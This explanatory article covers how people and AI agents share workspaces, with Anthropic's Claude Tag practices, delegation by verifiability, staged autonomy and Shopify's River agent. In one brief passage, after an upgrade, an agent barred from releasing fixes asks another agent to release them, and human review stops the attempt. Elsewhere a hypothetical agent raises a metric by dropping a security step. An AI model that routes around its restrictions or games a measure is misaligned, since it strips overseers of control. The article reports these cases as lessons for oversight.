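# How people and AI agents work in shared teams: common workspaces, open information and autonomy extended as work can be checked

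## What changes when an agent joins a team

A human-agent team is a group of several people and one or more AI agents that work towards common goals in the same space. An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step work with tools such as code, search and messaging. Given a task, an agent breaks it into steps, runs a search or a program, reads the result and picks the next step, continuing until it has something to hand over, whereas a simple chatbot stops after answering a question. In 2026, software companies began to sell agents that work inside the chat channels, documents and code repositories of whole teams.

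Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells agents built on them, has also published advice on running teams that include agents. *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) recommends making information visible by default, giving every person and agent a defined role, having people set the goals, and giving agents more autonomy as they prove reliable. Each of these practices addresses a question that rarely comes up when one person works with one assistant.

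### Private assistants and shared agents

A private assistant serves one person and takes instructions only from her. She connects her own calendar, files and code accounts, and the assistant works with her permissions, so it can read what she can read. She is responsible for any mess it makes.

A shared agent is one that several people can see and instruct. Anthropic calls this "multiplayer". In research on pair programming, *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a "shared AI", which addresses both programmers together, and a separate "personal AI" for each programmer. A shared agent works in a shared workspace, meaning the channels, documents, repositories and task lists that a team's people and agents use in common.

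Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* mentions three engineers and a product manager (who decides what a product should do) debugging a fault together in a channel where an agent also works. The details that follow are invented. The fault is that an online shop's checkout page charges some customers twice. The engineers are Ruth, Joel and Ines, and the product manager is Karl.

Ruth types the agent's name and asks it to find out why some orders produce two charges. What happens next depends on the product. In Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the messaging app Slack, the agent opens a session in a thread under her message, according to Anthropic's documentation. It copies the code into a sandbox, a temporary computer separate from the team's own machines, and runs it there. It also reads the channel's history and posts a checklist that it ticks off as it goes. A few minutes later, Joel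 replies in the thread that the trouble began after Tuesday's release. The agent takes this into account, although Joel did not start the task. Anyone in the channel can redirect the work or press a Stop button. The result is usually a draft pull request, a proposed change to the code that others can review before it enters the product. All four people find the link in the thread.

### Four questions from one channel

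An agent works from text it can reach. If Ruth and Joel discussed Tuesday's release by phone, and Ines keeps the list of affected customers in a private document, the agent has access to neither the discussion nor the list. Under default visibility, work and conversation are open to everyone inside a set boundary unless someone has a reason to restrict them. The agent could then search Ines's list, but so could everyone else inside the boundary, which is a problem if the list holds customers' names and addresses. The agent can also give people information they lack permission to see. Karl has no access to the payment code, but he can ask the agent to read it and explain it to him. Anthropic's response is an agent identity, meaning accounts and permissions that belong to the agent in a given channel and to none of the people who instruct it.

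Then there is the matter of who may give instructions. Ruth wants the smallest possible fix, Ines wants the agent to rewrite the payment module, and Karl wants it to drop both and count the affected customers first. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, set out formally how this differs from serving one person. With a single user, the agent should choose the action *a* that has the highest utility *u(a)* for that user. With N users, each person *i* has a utility function *Uᵢ*, a private context *Cᵢ* and a level of authority *pᵢ*, and the problem becomes:

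maximise Σ *wᵢ Uᵢ*(*a*; *Cᵢ*, *pᵢ*) over the actions *a* that the policy Π allows

Here *wᵢ* is the weight given to person *i*'s interests. The policy Π contains two kinds of hard rule. A request must not override a conflicting request from someone with more authority, and one person's private information may be shared only with people the policy authorises.

The formula is mainly useful for showing what has to be decided outside it. The messages from Ruth, Ines and Karl do not fix the weights or the policy, so somebody must decide beforehand whose word counts on which matters. According to Yang and colleagues, training does not settle this either, because language models normally learn from conversations with a single user. The interfaces they examined had no separate roles for several people, so everyone's messages had to go into one user role with the speakers' names attached as text.

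Teams also have to decide who is responsible for an agent's work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a log where administrators can see everything the agent did and who requested each task. If the fix stops the double charges but breaks refunds, the log will show that Ruth asked for it. But no log can establish who should answer for the damage: Ruth, Joel (whose hint steered the work) or Ines (who approved the change). Some teams therefore keep a roster, a written list of what each person and agent owns.

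Goals cause less trouble when the agent only does what people ask, since Ruth's request included its goal. But some agents are proactive, meaning they start work or speak without being asked. Claude Tag has an optional setting in which the agent flags information and follows up on threads that have gone quiet. A proactive agent in the debugging channel might propose replacing the old software library behind the fault, or adding a banner that tells customers to ignore the second charge for now. Both would reduce complaints. The team has to decide whether fewer complaints by Friday or sound payment code by spring matters more to the business, and the agent can follow that decision only if someone writes it down.

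Finally, the team must settle what the agent may do without approval. Reading code, running tests in a sandbox and drafting a pull request don't affect customers, but releasing the fix and sending refunds do. An approval gate requires a named participant to approve an action before it takes effect. *Agentic coding is now multiplayer*, an announcement from Slack's owner, Salesforce, describes one in which the agent packages its work for an expert, who signs it off in the channel before the code goes into the live product. Gates take up attention, and if Ruth has to approve every step, she might as well do the work herself. Without any gates, though, she will hear about mistakes from customers. How many she needs depends a good deal on how hard the agent's work is to check.

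### Verifiability, and what it leaves out

Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone can tell whether a piece of work is correct. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind list it among eleven task characteristics that affect whether and how to delegate a task. They put mathematical proofs and formally verified code at the high end and open-ended research at the low end. Most office work falls somewhere between, as three tasks from the debugging channel show.

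Joel checks the bug fix first, with a test that submits the same order twice within a second and counts the charges. The old code produces two charges and the new code produces one. The test takes seconds, and anyone can run it again after every later change. But it covers only the case Joel thought of, so a customer whose connection drops halfway through a payment may still pay twice. It also matters that Joel wrote the test, because an agent that writes both the fix and the test can build the same misunderstanding into both.

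Next, the agent drafts a technical document that tells other developers how to retry a failed payment safely. A program or another agent can check the document against a style guide with little effort, for example to see whether it uses the right product names and gives an example for every step. But the document can follow the style guide perfectly and still be wrong, so someone who knows the payment system has to check that it is accurate. That might take Ines half an hour, and she may be tempted to skip it if the style check finds no problems.

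The last task is a strategic choice between keeping the shop's own payment code and paying an outside firm to handle payments. The agent can write a persuasive memo in minutes, but no test exists for the memo's conclusion. The results will take a year or more to arrive and will be hard to separate from the effects of everything else that happened in that time. The team will also never see how the other option would have gone. To check the memo properly, Karl and the engineers would have to redo most of the thinking.

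Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition" to make more work checkable. A delegator hands over a task only if its outcome can be checked precisely, and otherwise keeps splitting it until each piece can be checked with the means available. The strategy memo can be partly split this way. The outside firms' fees can be checked, and so can the hours that engineers spent on payment faults last year. But a test probably couldn't decide how much the company minds depending on a supplier, however far the task was split.

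A highly verifiable task can still be risky. Tomašev and colleagues treat verifiability, criticality (how severe a failure would be) and reversibility (the degree to which someone can undo a task's effects) as separate characteristics. The refunds are highly verifiable because the payment records determine what the shop owes each customer, and a short script can check every amount to the cent. However, the sums may be large, and money sent to the wrong accounts is hard to recover. Nobody can prove which wording is best for the apology on the checkout page, but a clumsy one would do little harm, and Karl can replace it the next day. A task can also be irreversible but trivial, like a reminder that goes to the wrong colleague.

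A software release can be harder to undo than it looks. Engineers can restore the old version of a program in about a minute, but that doesn't reverse the charges customers paid in the meantime. The ability to undo a change is also less useful when errors are hard to detect, because someone has to notice the error first. Anyone could correct a wrong sentence in the retry guide in seconds, but it may mislead developers for months before someone notices it.

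### Widening autonomy in stages

Staged delegation means widening what an agent may do alone, step by step and separately for each kind of task. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for mixed teams of people and AI, has the team keep a register of what it delegates, at which tier of autonomy, why, and with what past performance. Reviewers record error rates, types of error, review time, and false acceptances, which are faulty results that a reviewer let through. The team uses these figures to move a kind of work up or down a tier. *HAIF* says that moving down should be routine and carry no stigma, arguing that organisations under pressure to produce tend to keep increasing delegation.

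In the debugging channel, Ruth might read every change for the first month. If the agent's corrections to page text hold up, the team could let it release them without review whenever the tests pass, while Ruth or Ines would still review changes to payment code. A good record on page text is weak evidence about payment code, so the team extends the agent's autonomy separately for each kind of work. Refunds might need Karl's approval however good the agent's record becomes, because a single error would be expensive.

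The scheme depends heavily on whether the agent's work can be checked. A clean record shows that an agent is reliable only if the checks would have caught its errors. A team can collect dozens of checked results from bug fixes in a few weeks, but it may get only one ambiguous result a year from strategy decisions, which leaves almost no record to justify wider permissions.

### From private tools to shared channels

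Nuñez (2026) reported in *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* that until mid-2026 most work with coding agents took place between one person and one agent, where no one else could see it. Anthropic launched Claude Tag on June 23, 2026, as a beta for business customers, replacing its earlier Slack app. Reuters' *Anthropic launches Claude Tag in Slack with plans for wider rollout* (2026) quoted Slack's general manager, Rob Seaman, on the difference: "Instead of a private back-and-forth, Claude Tag shows up in the open."

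Slack's own product, Slack Code, followed on August 20. When someone tags a coding agent in a conversation, the agent opens a separate channel for the task, and Slack (2026) told developers that the earlier context carries over. Constantin (2026), in *Slack Code puts Claude and ChatGPT in the same channel*, described tabs for the conversation, the plan, the line-by-line code changes and a live preview. Slack Code archives the channel when the task ends and keeps the record. Agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub, Cognition and Vercel worked with it from the start. Salesforce, which has an obvious interest in moving work into Slack, argued that when one person works with an agent outside Slack, colleagues can't see the work and context is lost.

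These products may not always require human approval. Jeff Wang, an executive at Cognition, told Nuñez that a person still approves every code change before it is merged into the main program, but that this might stop within about a year.

Earlier laboratory research is a poor guide to such arrangements. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 54 experimental studies published before April 2025. In 34 of them the team was one human and one AI. Seven put two humans with one AI, and none combined several humans with several AIs. Many of the tasks were games or image sorting, and in 18 studies the human's part was to accept or reject the AI's recommendations. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) adds that the people in such experiments were often strangers brought together for a short session, and that in some studies a hidden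 human played the AI. Its authors work at Google and studied an agent that Google built, so they had reason to stress the difference between experiments and real teams, but the review supports their point about team size. Controlled experiments can isolate causes that are hard to see in a busy office, but they are much less informative about a team like Ruth, Joel, Ines and Karl, who have worked together for years, keep some things private, and will still disagree next month about who approved the fix.

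## Anthropic's rules for its own human-agent teams

Anthropic published *Building effective human-agent teams* on June 24, 2026, the day after it launched Claude Tag. Kristen Swanson of its education team wrote the article, drawing on several months of Anthropic staff working with shared agents in Slack. At launch, Anthropic credited the internal version of Claude Tag with 65% of its product team's code. The article sets out four lessons, and an online course turns them into practical steps. Anthropic doesn't present the lessons as new. Good teams have long written down their goals and decisions, and the article claims only that neglecting this does more harm when a team includes agents.

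### Open work inside a few boundaries

Anthropic's teams work "in public", meaning in view of the rest of the company, because an agent, unlike a new employee, can't pick things up in corridors or at lunch. In Anthropic's words, "if it's not written down and accessible, it doesn't exist." New channels are therefore open to the whole company by default, and people record every decision in a channel, a document or the meeting notes. If a team decides something in a meeting or a private message, someone posts it the same day, according to Anthropic's course.

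Anthropic draws security boundaries around large areas, such as a whole Slack workspace, document library or collection of meeting transcripts. Every person and agent inside a boundary has open access to the information there. Anthropic argues that people and agents both find it hard to decide item by item whether a channel should be private, whether Joel can see a file or whether an agent may read a thread. A few clear boundaries, it argues, spare them from making dozens of these decisions every week.

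Open information should help agents make better suggestions. An agent that can read last week's minutes won't propose a project the team has just dropped, and one that can read another team's product plans can recommend a design that already worked there. Agents also read much faster than people, so they find related work that nobody had time to look for. For sensitive matters, staff can send Claude a direct message or use one of Anthropic's private applications.

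Large boundaries replace many small decisions with a few big ones, and a mistake in a big one exposes more. Channel permissions in Claude Tag can limit what an agent reaches, but they don't restrict what colleagues open for themselves. Anthropic doesn't discuss how often sensitive files end up on the wrong side of a boundary. In its course, it does ask teams that lean toward privacy a useful question, which is what they keep private only out of habit.

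### One owner for every job

Anthropic gives every person and agent a defined role and the tools that role requires. One agent might be responsible for a project's data analysis, another might enforce the design standard, and a third might summarise user research. The data analysis agent needs access to the company's database, and an agent that tests web pages needs to operate a browser. Anthropic warns in the course that agents without the right access tend to guess or do superficial work.

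The main reason for defining roles is to avoid duplication. Without defined roles, according to Anthropic, people run private agents that repeat each other's work and scatter the results. If five people ask five assistants for last week's sales, they may get five slightly different numbers. A shared agent can calculate the figure once and post it where everyone sees it.

One of Anthropic's engineering teams began writing rosters because they made its work easier to direct. The team describes each agent's role in a skill file, a text document with instructions for a kind of work. Other teams can copy the file to set up the same type of agent. When new releases became complicated, the team added an agent to manage them.

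The course turns the roster into an exercise. A team lists its recurring jobs and gives each job one owner. The agent may propose the list from what it can read, but people decide. Anthropic has the team note who leads each job, who prepares the work, how often it runs and how someone checks it, and mark one job that it would not hand to an agent yet. For the team with the faulty checkout page, a roster might look like this (the entries are invented):

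| Job | Leads | Prepares | How often | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing on payment faults | Agent | Agent | Every morning | Karl compares it with a rubric |
| Corrections to page text | Agent | Agent | As reports arrive | Automatic tests, then Joel |
| Changes to payment code | Ruth | Agent | As needed | Tests, a second agent, then Ines |
| Refunds | Karl | Agent | Weekly | A script compares amounts with payment records |
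| Choice of payment supplier | Karl | Karl and Ruth (no agent yet) | Once | Discussion with the whole team |

The entry for page text makes an agent the owner of a job. That settles who does the work, but nobody can discipline an agent or hold it liable when a correction goes wrong. Anthropic's engineers cover this with a rule that every pull request has a named human owner, according to *Claude on call*, an Anthropic engineer's account of an agent that investigates failures in the company's code-testing system.

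### A written goal, and who may propose work towards it

Some of Anthropic's agents only complete the tasks people give them. Anthropic considers those that also suggest new projects the most important, and these agents need a way to tell useful projects from pointless ones. The people on a team therefore debate and write down a "north star", an ambitious long-term goal that follows from the company's mission and business aims, and share it with the agents. They also name the agents that may propose work towards it, since few teams will trust every agent equally. Staff keep time free in their calendars for the most important discussions.

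For example, an internal tools team's goal was to "make product onboarding more helpful". One of its agents proposed new wording for the error messages people saw during setup. The team adopted the changes, and Anthropic says onboarding success rose measurably the following week.

The example also shows that a written goal can leave its measure open. Anthropic's course defines a north star as ambitious and measurable, but "more helpful" has no unit, so somebody had to pick a measure. If the team counts how many people finish the setup, an agent could raise the number by proposing to remove a security step that users find tedious. People who want to keep control of the goal therefore need to choose the measure too.

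One possible reason for people to set the goals is that they have better judgement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report on how far AI has taken over the company's own research, found that Claude still lagged well behind people in choosing goals, but that its judgement on smaller decisions was improving. The researchers collected 129 moments at which a person had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's choice to the person's in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64% for the best model of April 2026. Because the sample included only poor human choices, the figures don't show that Claude has better judgement overall. But if judgement were the only reason to leave goals to people, the case for doing so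 would weaken with each new model. A stronger reason is that the people who run a business have the authority to decide what it is for, and must answer for the result.

### Autonomy in proportion to reliability

The last lesson is to give an agent more autonomy as it proves reliable. Anthropic compares agents to new colleagues, who need several rounds of feedback because much of what a team knows about doing a task well has never been written down. People have to try an agent on many tasks to find out what it can do, how to describe the goal and which instructions it needs.

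For the first two weeks, Anthropic's course recommends one shared channel, one agent, and three to five people who trust each other and have a project to finish. The agent's first job should be visible to all of them, such as a morning briefing. A person reviews the briefing for the first few days and tells the agent what to improve. Mistakes in a briefing do little harm, and several readers can notice them.

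The team then writes a rubric for every task it gives the agent, a list of what the result must contain or achieve to pass. For the briefing on payment faults, the rubric might require a link to the record of each fault, the number of customers affected and the name of whoever is working on it. When someone has to explain the same thing twice, they turn the explanation into written instructions. Once the agent has succeeded at one kind of task "several times in a row", the team gives it more freedom with tasks of that kind. At the end of each week, everyone discusses what needs to change.

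"Several times in a row" is a weak standard. An agent that fails one time in five will still get through five tasks without an error about a third of the time. That may be good enough for a briefing, but not for payment code. Anthropic's security engineers are stricter when they introduce a new AI code reviewer, as Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, describes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. At first the reviewer can only post comments, which a person has to approve, and staff try to slip malicious changes past it. The engineers also sort the company's code by risk, and some codebases always require human approval.

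#### Checks before a person looks

Anthropic's best long-running agents check their own work in several ways before a person reviews it, so that the reviewer spends less time on obvious faults. They run tests on code and check documents against rubrics or style guides. Anthropic also recommends a "Doer-Verifier" arrangement, in which one agent does the task and a second agent checks the result. The task includes the instruction to use a verifier, so nobody has to remember to ask for the check.

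Anthropic's most detailed figures on such checks come from code review. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* announced a system in March 2026 in which several agents search a pull request for bugs in parallel, test each suspected bug to weed out false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. Before Anthropic introduced the system, 16% of its pull requests received substantive comments, and afterwards 54% did. The agents found issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues each. They once flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped a live service from authenticating its users. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it.

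Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This suggests few false alarms but doesn't measure how many bugs the agents missed. Anthropic reported in June that, in a test on old code, the automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. These bugs were hard cases, since all of them had escaped the checks in use at the time.

Agents can also miss a lot in ordinary office work. In *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag*, Todorova (2026) describes an employee who asked Claude for every product problem that business customers had reported in the previous week. Claude listed 37, then found 15 more when she asked it to check its work. If all 15 were genuine, the first list had missed at least 29% of the total. The second pass helped, but the same agent did it, so both passes may have missed some of the same problems. Clinton's team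 tries to reduce this risk by giving each reviewing agent a narrow subject and a separate context.

#### New models, new tests

Some of what a team has learned about an agent no longer applies when the model behind it changes. Anthropic advises teams to retest their tasks, because old prompts may need new wording and restrictions that once helped may hold back a more capable model. More capable models can also find ways around restrictions. After one upgrade, according to Clinton, an agent that was not allowed to release fixes asked another agent to do it, and a human review stopped the attempt. Retesting should therefore check whether restrictions still work as well as whether they are still needed. Anthropic doesn't say whether an agent should keep the autonomy it earned under an older model while the team runs these tests.

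### How one team worked through a backlog

In the article's fullest example, an engineering leader at Anthropic took over a team with a large backlog of work and invited a few people and a few agents to help him sort it.

One set of agents read every item on the list, determined whether anyone was already dealing with it and, if not, scored its complexity. A second set used the scores to pick out the items of low and medium complexity and wrote code changes for them.

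At first, people reviewed every decision the agents made and marked the ones that needed human input. Suppose one item was to make the order history page faster. An agent could do this by storing a copy of each customer's history, but customers would sometimes see old information. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the shop's customers expect, so a reviewer would mark the decision for human input. The team then taught the agents to bring such decisions directly to a person, so that someone would always take part in decisions with hard trade-offs.

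Every week, the agents compiled a report that included "lessons & missteps", meant to keep them from repeating mistakes. Over time, the leader gave them more complex changes and spent less time guiding their daily work.

The order of these steps matters because people saw all the decisions before they relied on agents to select the important ones, so they knew what the agents tended to get wrong. After the change, a hard decision that an agent mistook for a routine one might never reach a person. The complexity scores have a similar weakness, because simple changes can have serious consequences. The one-line change that would have broken authentication would probably have scored low. Clinton describes a safeguard not mentioned in the backlog example, in which the company logs every automated approval with the reasons for it and people check a sample weighted towards risky code.

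*Claude on call* gives a more detailed example of a record of mistakes. After each incident, the agent that investigates test failures adds an entry to a file, recording what happened, the cause, the fix and any trap worth remembering. It reads the file before every new investigation. If a pattern keeps recurring, the engineers move it into the agent's standing instructions. One entry records a mistake by the engineer who built the agent, who had drawn a conclusion from a configuration file before looking at the measurements.

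Such files need supervision, because a wrong lesson would affect every later task. One of Anthropic's lawyers has an agent that checks marketing material. Each Friday it reviews the lawyers' feedback and proposes changes to its instructions, which take effect only if she approves them. Even a well-kept file contains only the mistakes that someone noticed, and correct instructions can go out of date. Peng and Zhao (2026), in *Self-service data analytics in Slack*, found that an agent working from last Tuesday's instructions gives last Tuesday's wrong answer "with full confidence". Their agent, which answers questions about company data, therefore rereads its instructions at the start of every conversation.

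### Protecting human attention

As the backlog agents became more independent, their questions and finished changes competed for the same few people's time. The leader told them to collect their questions so that a person could answer them together, to repeat the background each time, and to limit how many things anyone had to look at. Other teams at Anthropic have an agent whose only job is to decide which messages should reach people, and when. Some also cap how much work agents may do in a day. Anthropic says the caps keep the number of items awaiting review manageable and help people keep up skills that matter to them.

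A cap of this kind conflicts with the usual reason for buying agents, which is to get more done. But if Ruth can properly review eight payment changes a day and the agents write twenty, the other twelve must wait or go through with less scrutiny. Fung (2026), who directs the Claude Code team at Anthropic, reports in *Running an AI-native engineering org* that verification, code review and security became the bottlenecks once writing code stopped slowing the team down. Claude now handles style, tests and many bugs, while people concentrate on work that needs their expertise, such as security-sensitive code and legal risk.

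*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at another software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By the end of the study, each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review covered more pull requests than human review within months of the order, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

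The rate of reversed changes and the number of later fixes both stayed flat. The automated reviewers may have made up for the thinner human review, or the changes may contain faults that take longer to surface. Either way, the study is a warning for any team that widens an agent's autonomy after a run of approvals. An approval is good evidence of reliability only when the reviewer read the change closely, rather than rushing to get through forty more.

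### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic supports its fourth lesson by reporting that engineers have sent agents to handle 500 bug fixes independently. It doesn't say how many fixes the agents attempted, how many later failed, how serious the bugs were or how long the work took. The agents were very reliable if 500 fixes succeeded out of 510, but if 500 succeeded out of 1,000, someone had to deal with a lot of bad code.

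*When AI builds itself* offers somewhat better evidence. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, a result engineers can observe in the running system. In May, Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months; the other sessions fell short or needed correction. A Claude model judged the results. The figure covers sessions in Claude Code, so it is weak evidence of how agents perform when a whole team instructs them.

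Peng and Zhao's shared data agent reached about 95% accuracy in tests, and they record every question it handles in Slack. Each record includes the version of the agent's instructions, any thumbs-down and any correction from the person who asked, so the team can see which subjects the agent handles badly. This feedback probably undercounts the errors, though, because people who rarely look at a number are likely to accept a wrong one, as Peng and Zhao observe.

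The onboarding example is weaker still, because Anthropic gives neither the size of the improvement nor a comparison group. The new error messages may have helped, or that week's new users may have been easier to onboard. He and colleagues made a more careful comparison. They measured how each developer's output changed after that person began using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept growing with use, but the company only approached its target in the tenth month. The researchers could not determine the exact size of the effect, because developers chose when to start. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

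Anthropic also doesn't report how often a team took autonomy away from an agent, or what would make it do so. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose explicit rules for both directions. They work at a start-up, Pheo, that is developing a system of this kind. For each skill, they divide the agent's work into batches and calculate the correction rate ρ, the share of results that a person had to correct. The agent moves up a level only if

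ρ(current batch) < ρ(three batches earlier) and ρ(current batch) ≤ τ,

where τ is the highest rate the team will accept. If the team has a reliable way to score quality, enough results must also pass that score, and a person must authorise the promotion. Demotion needs no authorisation. It happens automatically if the correction rate climbs above a second threshold or if the agent meets work too unlike what it has handled before.

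Suppose τ is 10% and each batch contains 20 results. An agent that needed six corrections in an early batch and two in the batch three later qualifies, because its correction rate fell from 30% to 10%. Taken literally, the rule would never promote an agent that needed no corrections from the start, because its rate can't fall below zero. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that the correction rate will also drop if the reviewer stops paying attention, so they recommend occasional seeded checks, in which the team plants a known error to see whether the reviewer catches it. Their small pilot tested how to score and restore the quality of an agent's answers, but not whether these promotion rules work.

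Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusions. The article ends with an invitation to build shared agents with Claude Tag or Claude Code, and the later articles in the series feature companies that use Claude. In Anthropic's *Agents you can coach* (2026), the product chief of Asana, which makes project management software, recommends similar practices: defined roles, shared memory and work that everyone can see. These interviews show that other firms find the advice usable, but Anthropic chose whom to interview. In another interview, Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*, Slack's product chief, Jaime DeLanghe, said that connecting AI use to better business results still takes "a lot of leaps of faith".

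## Shopify and Slack: agents that work in public channels

Shopify, a Canadian company whose software runs online shops, has a shared agent called River that works in the company's Slack. River reads and writes code, runs tests, opens pull requests, queries company data and examines records from live systems. Unlike Claude at Anthropic, which staff can message directly about sensitive matters, River politely declines direct messages and suggests opening a public channel. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, explained this rule in *Learning on the Shop floor* (2026), a post he sent to all staff in May. Lütke works with River in his own channel, where more than 100 colleagues follow along, add background and help with reviews.

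Lütke defends the rule by arguing that people learn a craft by watching others practise it. He left school at 16 for an apprenticeship at a Siemens subsidiary, and learned to program by spending time near good programmers. Shopify's engineers once learned in a similar way at the office, where junior and senior engineers sat together in groups of five to eight. Most of the staff now work remotely, and only the person typing learns from a private chat with an agent. In a public channel, a support engineer can watch a backend engineer get River to find the right log query, and do the same the next day. New employees can scroll back to see how experienced colleagues phrase requests before making their first one.

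In Farnam Street's *Tobi Lütke*, a podcast interview from September 2026, Lütke called the rule a late choice and one of his favourites. In his May post, he wrote that it felt "odd at first", because asking for help is different when the whole company can see the question.

### From a question to a searchable thread

*Under the river*, an article by Shopify's engineers, lists the steps of a thread that goes well. The example here follows those steps with invented details.

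A support engineer types River's name in a public channel and asks why some shops send their order confirmations an hour late. River reads the code that sends the emails, queries the logs and posts a partial finding that the late messages are waiting in a queue behind marketing emails. A developer on the email team sees a link to the thread and replies that her team moved confirmations to a separate queue last month, so River should look only for shops that the move missed. River narrows its search without starting again, finds 40 such shops and opens a pull request that moves them to the new queue. The developer reviews the change and merges it.

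The correction came early enough to save work because River had posted its partial finding publicly. In a private session, the support engineer might have accepted the first explanation, and the email team would have learned of the mistake only when it received a pull request to fix a queue it had already replaced.

The thread stays searchable, so the next person with late emails can start from it. Shopify also keeps a full log of each session in a database, separate from the temporary machine where River runs code. If that machine fails, a new one continues from the log. Half of sessions last less than 19 minutes, and in the median session River uses tools 50 times, for example to open a file or run a test.

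### How a lesson reaches River's instructions

People benefit from a searchable thread only if they search for it, so Shopify encourages them to record what they learned from a session in a place where River will read it. In the email example, the developer might add a line to an AGENTS.md file, a text file of instructions for agents kept with the code: "There are two email queues. Check which one the shop uses." She could also put the steps of the investigation into a skill file, which River loads when it gets a similar task. Teams can choose which skills and instructions River loads in their channels. According to Lütke, twelve other teams reused one skill that explained the company's checkout data.

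River also revises its own notes. At night or in other quiet hours, it reviews the day's conversations in a process that Lütke calls "dreaming". It considers what went well, where it struggled, and whether a change to a skill file would have prevented a mistake. The resulting notes are text files, and River receives those about the person asking and the channel at the start of a later session.

Some lessons lead to new software. River used to spend up to 30 minutes at the end of a task trying to work out which of Shopify's tests applied to its change. The engineers concluded that choosing tests was hard for people too, and trained a small machine-learning model to predict which ones a change needs. River now runs a single command that is also available to everyone else.

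The nightly review would also work on private conversations if the company let River reread them. Public channels add something only when people take part, such as when a developer corrects a thread she didn't start or a new employee learns by reading. Lütke's examples of such learning are plausible, but they are anecdotes from the executive who chose the rule.

### What the usage figures count

Shopify has published two sets of figures for River, each covering 30 days.

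| Period | People | Channels | Sessions | River's code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To early May 2026 (Lütke) | 5,938 | 4,450 | Not given | 1,870 opened in the final week |
| A later period (Shopify) | More than 7,000 | 5,170 | 59,918 | 3,536 merged |

In the later period there was about one merged change for every 17 sessions (59,918 ÷ 3,536 ≈ 16.9). Many sessions never aim at a code change, so this ratio is not a success rate. People ask River to explain how something works, summarise a discussion, draw a diagram or look up a number. An investigation may also find, correctly, that the code needs no change. Some changes take several sessions, and others were probably still waiting for review when the 30 days ended.

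The merge rate comes closer to measuring success. It is presumably the share of River's pull requests that people merge, and Lütke reported that it had risen from 36% to 77% in two months. The rate is still ambiguous, because someone who asks for three versions of a page and merges only the best one may be delighted with a merge rate of 33%. Merged changes can also contain faults.

The two sets of figures are also hard to reconcile. At the pace of that week in May, River would open about 8,000 pull requests in 30 days. If people merged 77% of them, there would be roughly 6,200 merged pull requests, far more than the 3,536 in the later count. The week in May may have been unusually busy. Different definitions don't obviously explain the gap, because the later figure covers changes that River "coauthored", which should be the broader category.

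Lütke wrote in May that River had written about one in eight of the changes merged in the previous week. In September he guessed, while speaking, that up to half of Shopify's pull requests now began in conversations in the company chat. The two figures are a poor measure of growth because the first counts merged changes and the second counts changes created.

The number of users is weak evidence of how much people like River. Lütke told staff in 2025 that using AI was "a baseline expectation", and that they should show why AI couldn't do a job before asking for more resources (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone*). Employees therefore have a reason to use the agent whether or not it helps them, and in a public channel everyone can see them using it.

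### Why did the merge rate rise?

Lütke credits the improvement to employees who followed River's threads, saw what held it up and added the missing knowledge to its instructions. He rules out the most obvious alternative, a better model: "We did not retrain a model. We did not switch models." If he is right, the improvement came from something other than the model, but better instructions are only one possible cause.

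Another possible explanation is that people changed what they asked for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people merge 90% of River's small fixes and 20% of its large changes. If small fixes make up 23% of its pull requests, the overall merge rate is 36%. If they make up 81%, the rate is 77%. A shift towards easier work could therefore produce the whole rise even if River did no better at either kind of task. Such a shift is likely, because people who watch an agent fail at large changes stop asking for them. Learning this in public would be useful, but it isn't the improvement Lütke describes.

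The starting point may have been unusually low. River launched roughly two months before the engineers published their article, so the 36% seems to come from its first weeks. New users open experimental pull requests they never intend to merge. They also give vague instructions at first and improve with practice. Watching colleagues may help them improve faster, as Lütke argues, but people who use a private assistant for two months also improve.

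Better tools could also have contributed. The command that picks the right tests would help River catch its own errors before a reviewer saw them, but Lütke doesn't say when Shopify introduced it. If it came before May, it would support part of his account, because the engineers built it after seeing River struggle, although the fix was new software. River also benefited from Shopify's work, begun in early 2024, to move its code into a single repository and make its development environments reproducible. A company with scattered code and unreliable tests could copy the rule about public channels and see much less improvement.

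Finally, the merge rate depends on how strict the reviewers are. He and his colleagues found that people at another software company increasingly approved changes without comment as AI-written code piled up. If the same happened at Shopify, the merge rate would rise without the changes getting any better. Shopify's head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Doerrfeld (2026), in *Inside Shopify’s high-intensity engineering culture*, that the company also runs hundreds of thousands of automated tests before anything goes live.

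Shopify could separate some of these causes with the logs it already keeps. Its engineers could rerun a sample of requests from River's first month on the same model, once with the old instructions and once with the new ones, and have reviewers judge the results without knowing which instructions were used. This would hold the tasks, users and model constant. To find out whether watching others helps, they could compare new users who had followed other people's threads with new users who hadn't, although keener employees probably read more threads anyway. Lütke's explanation reasonably accounts for part of the rise, but nobody can tell how much without such comparisons.

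### Careless work in full view

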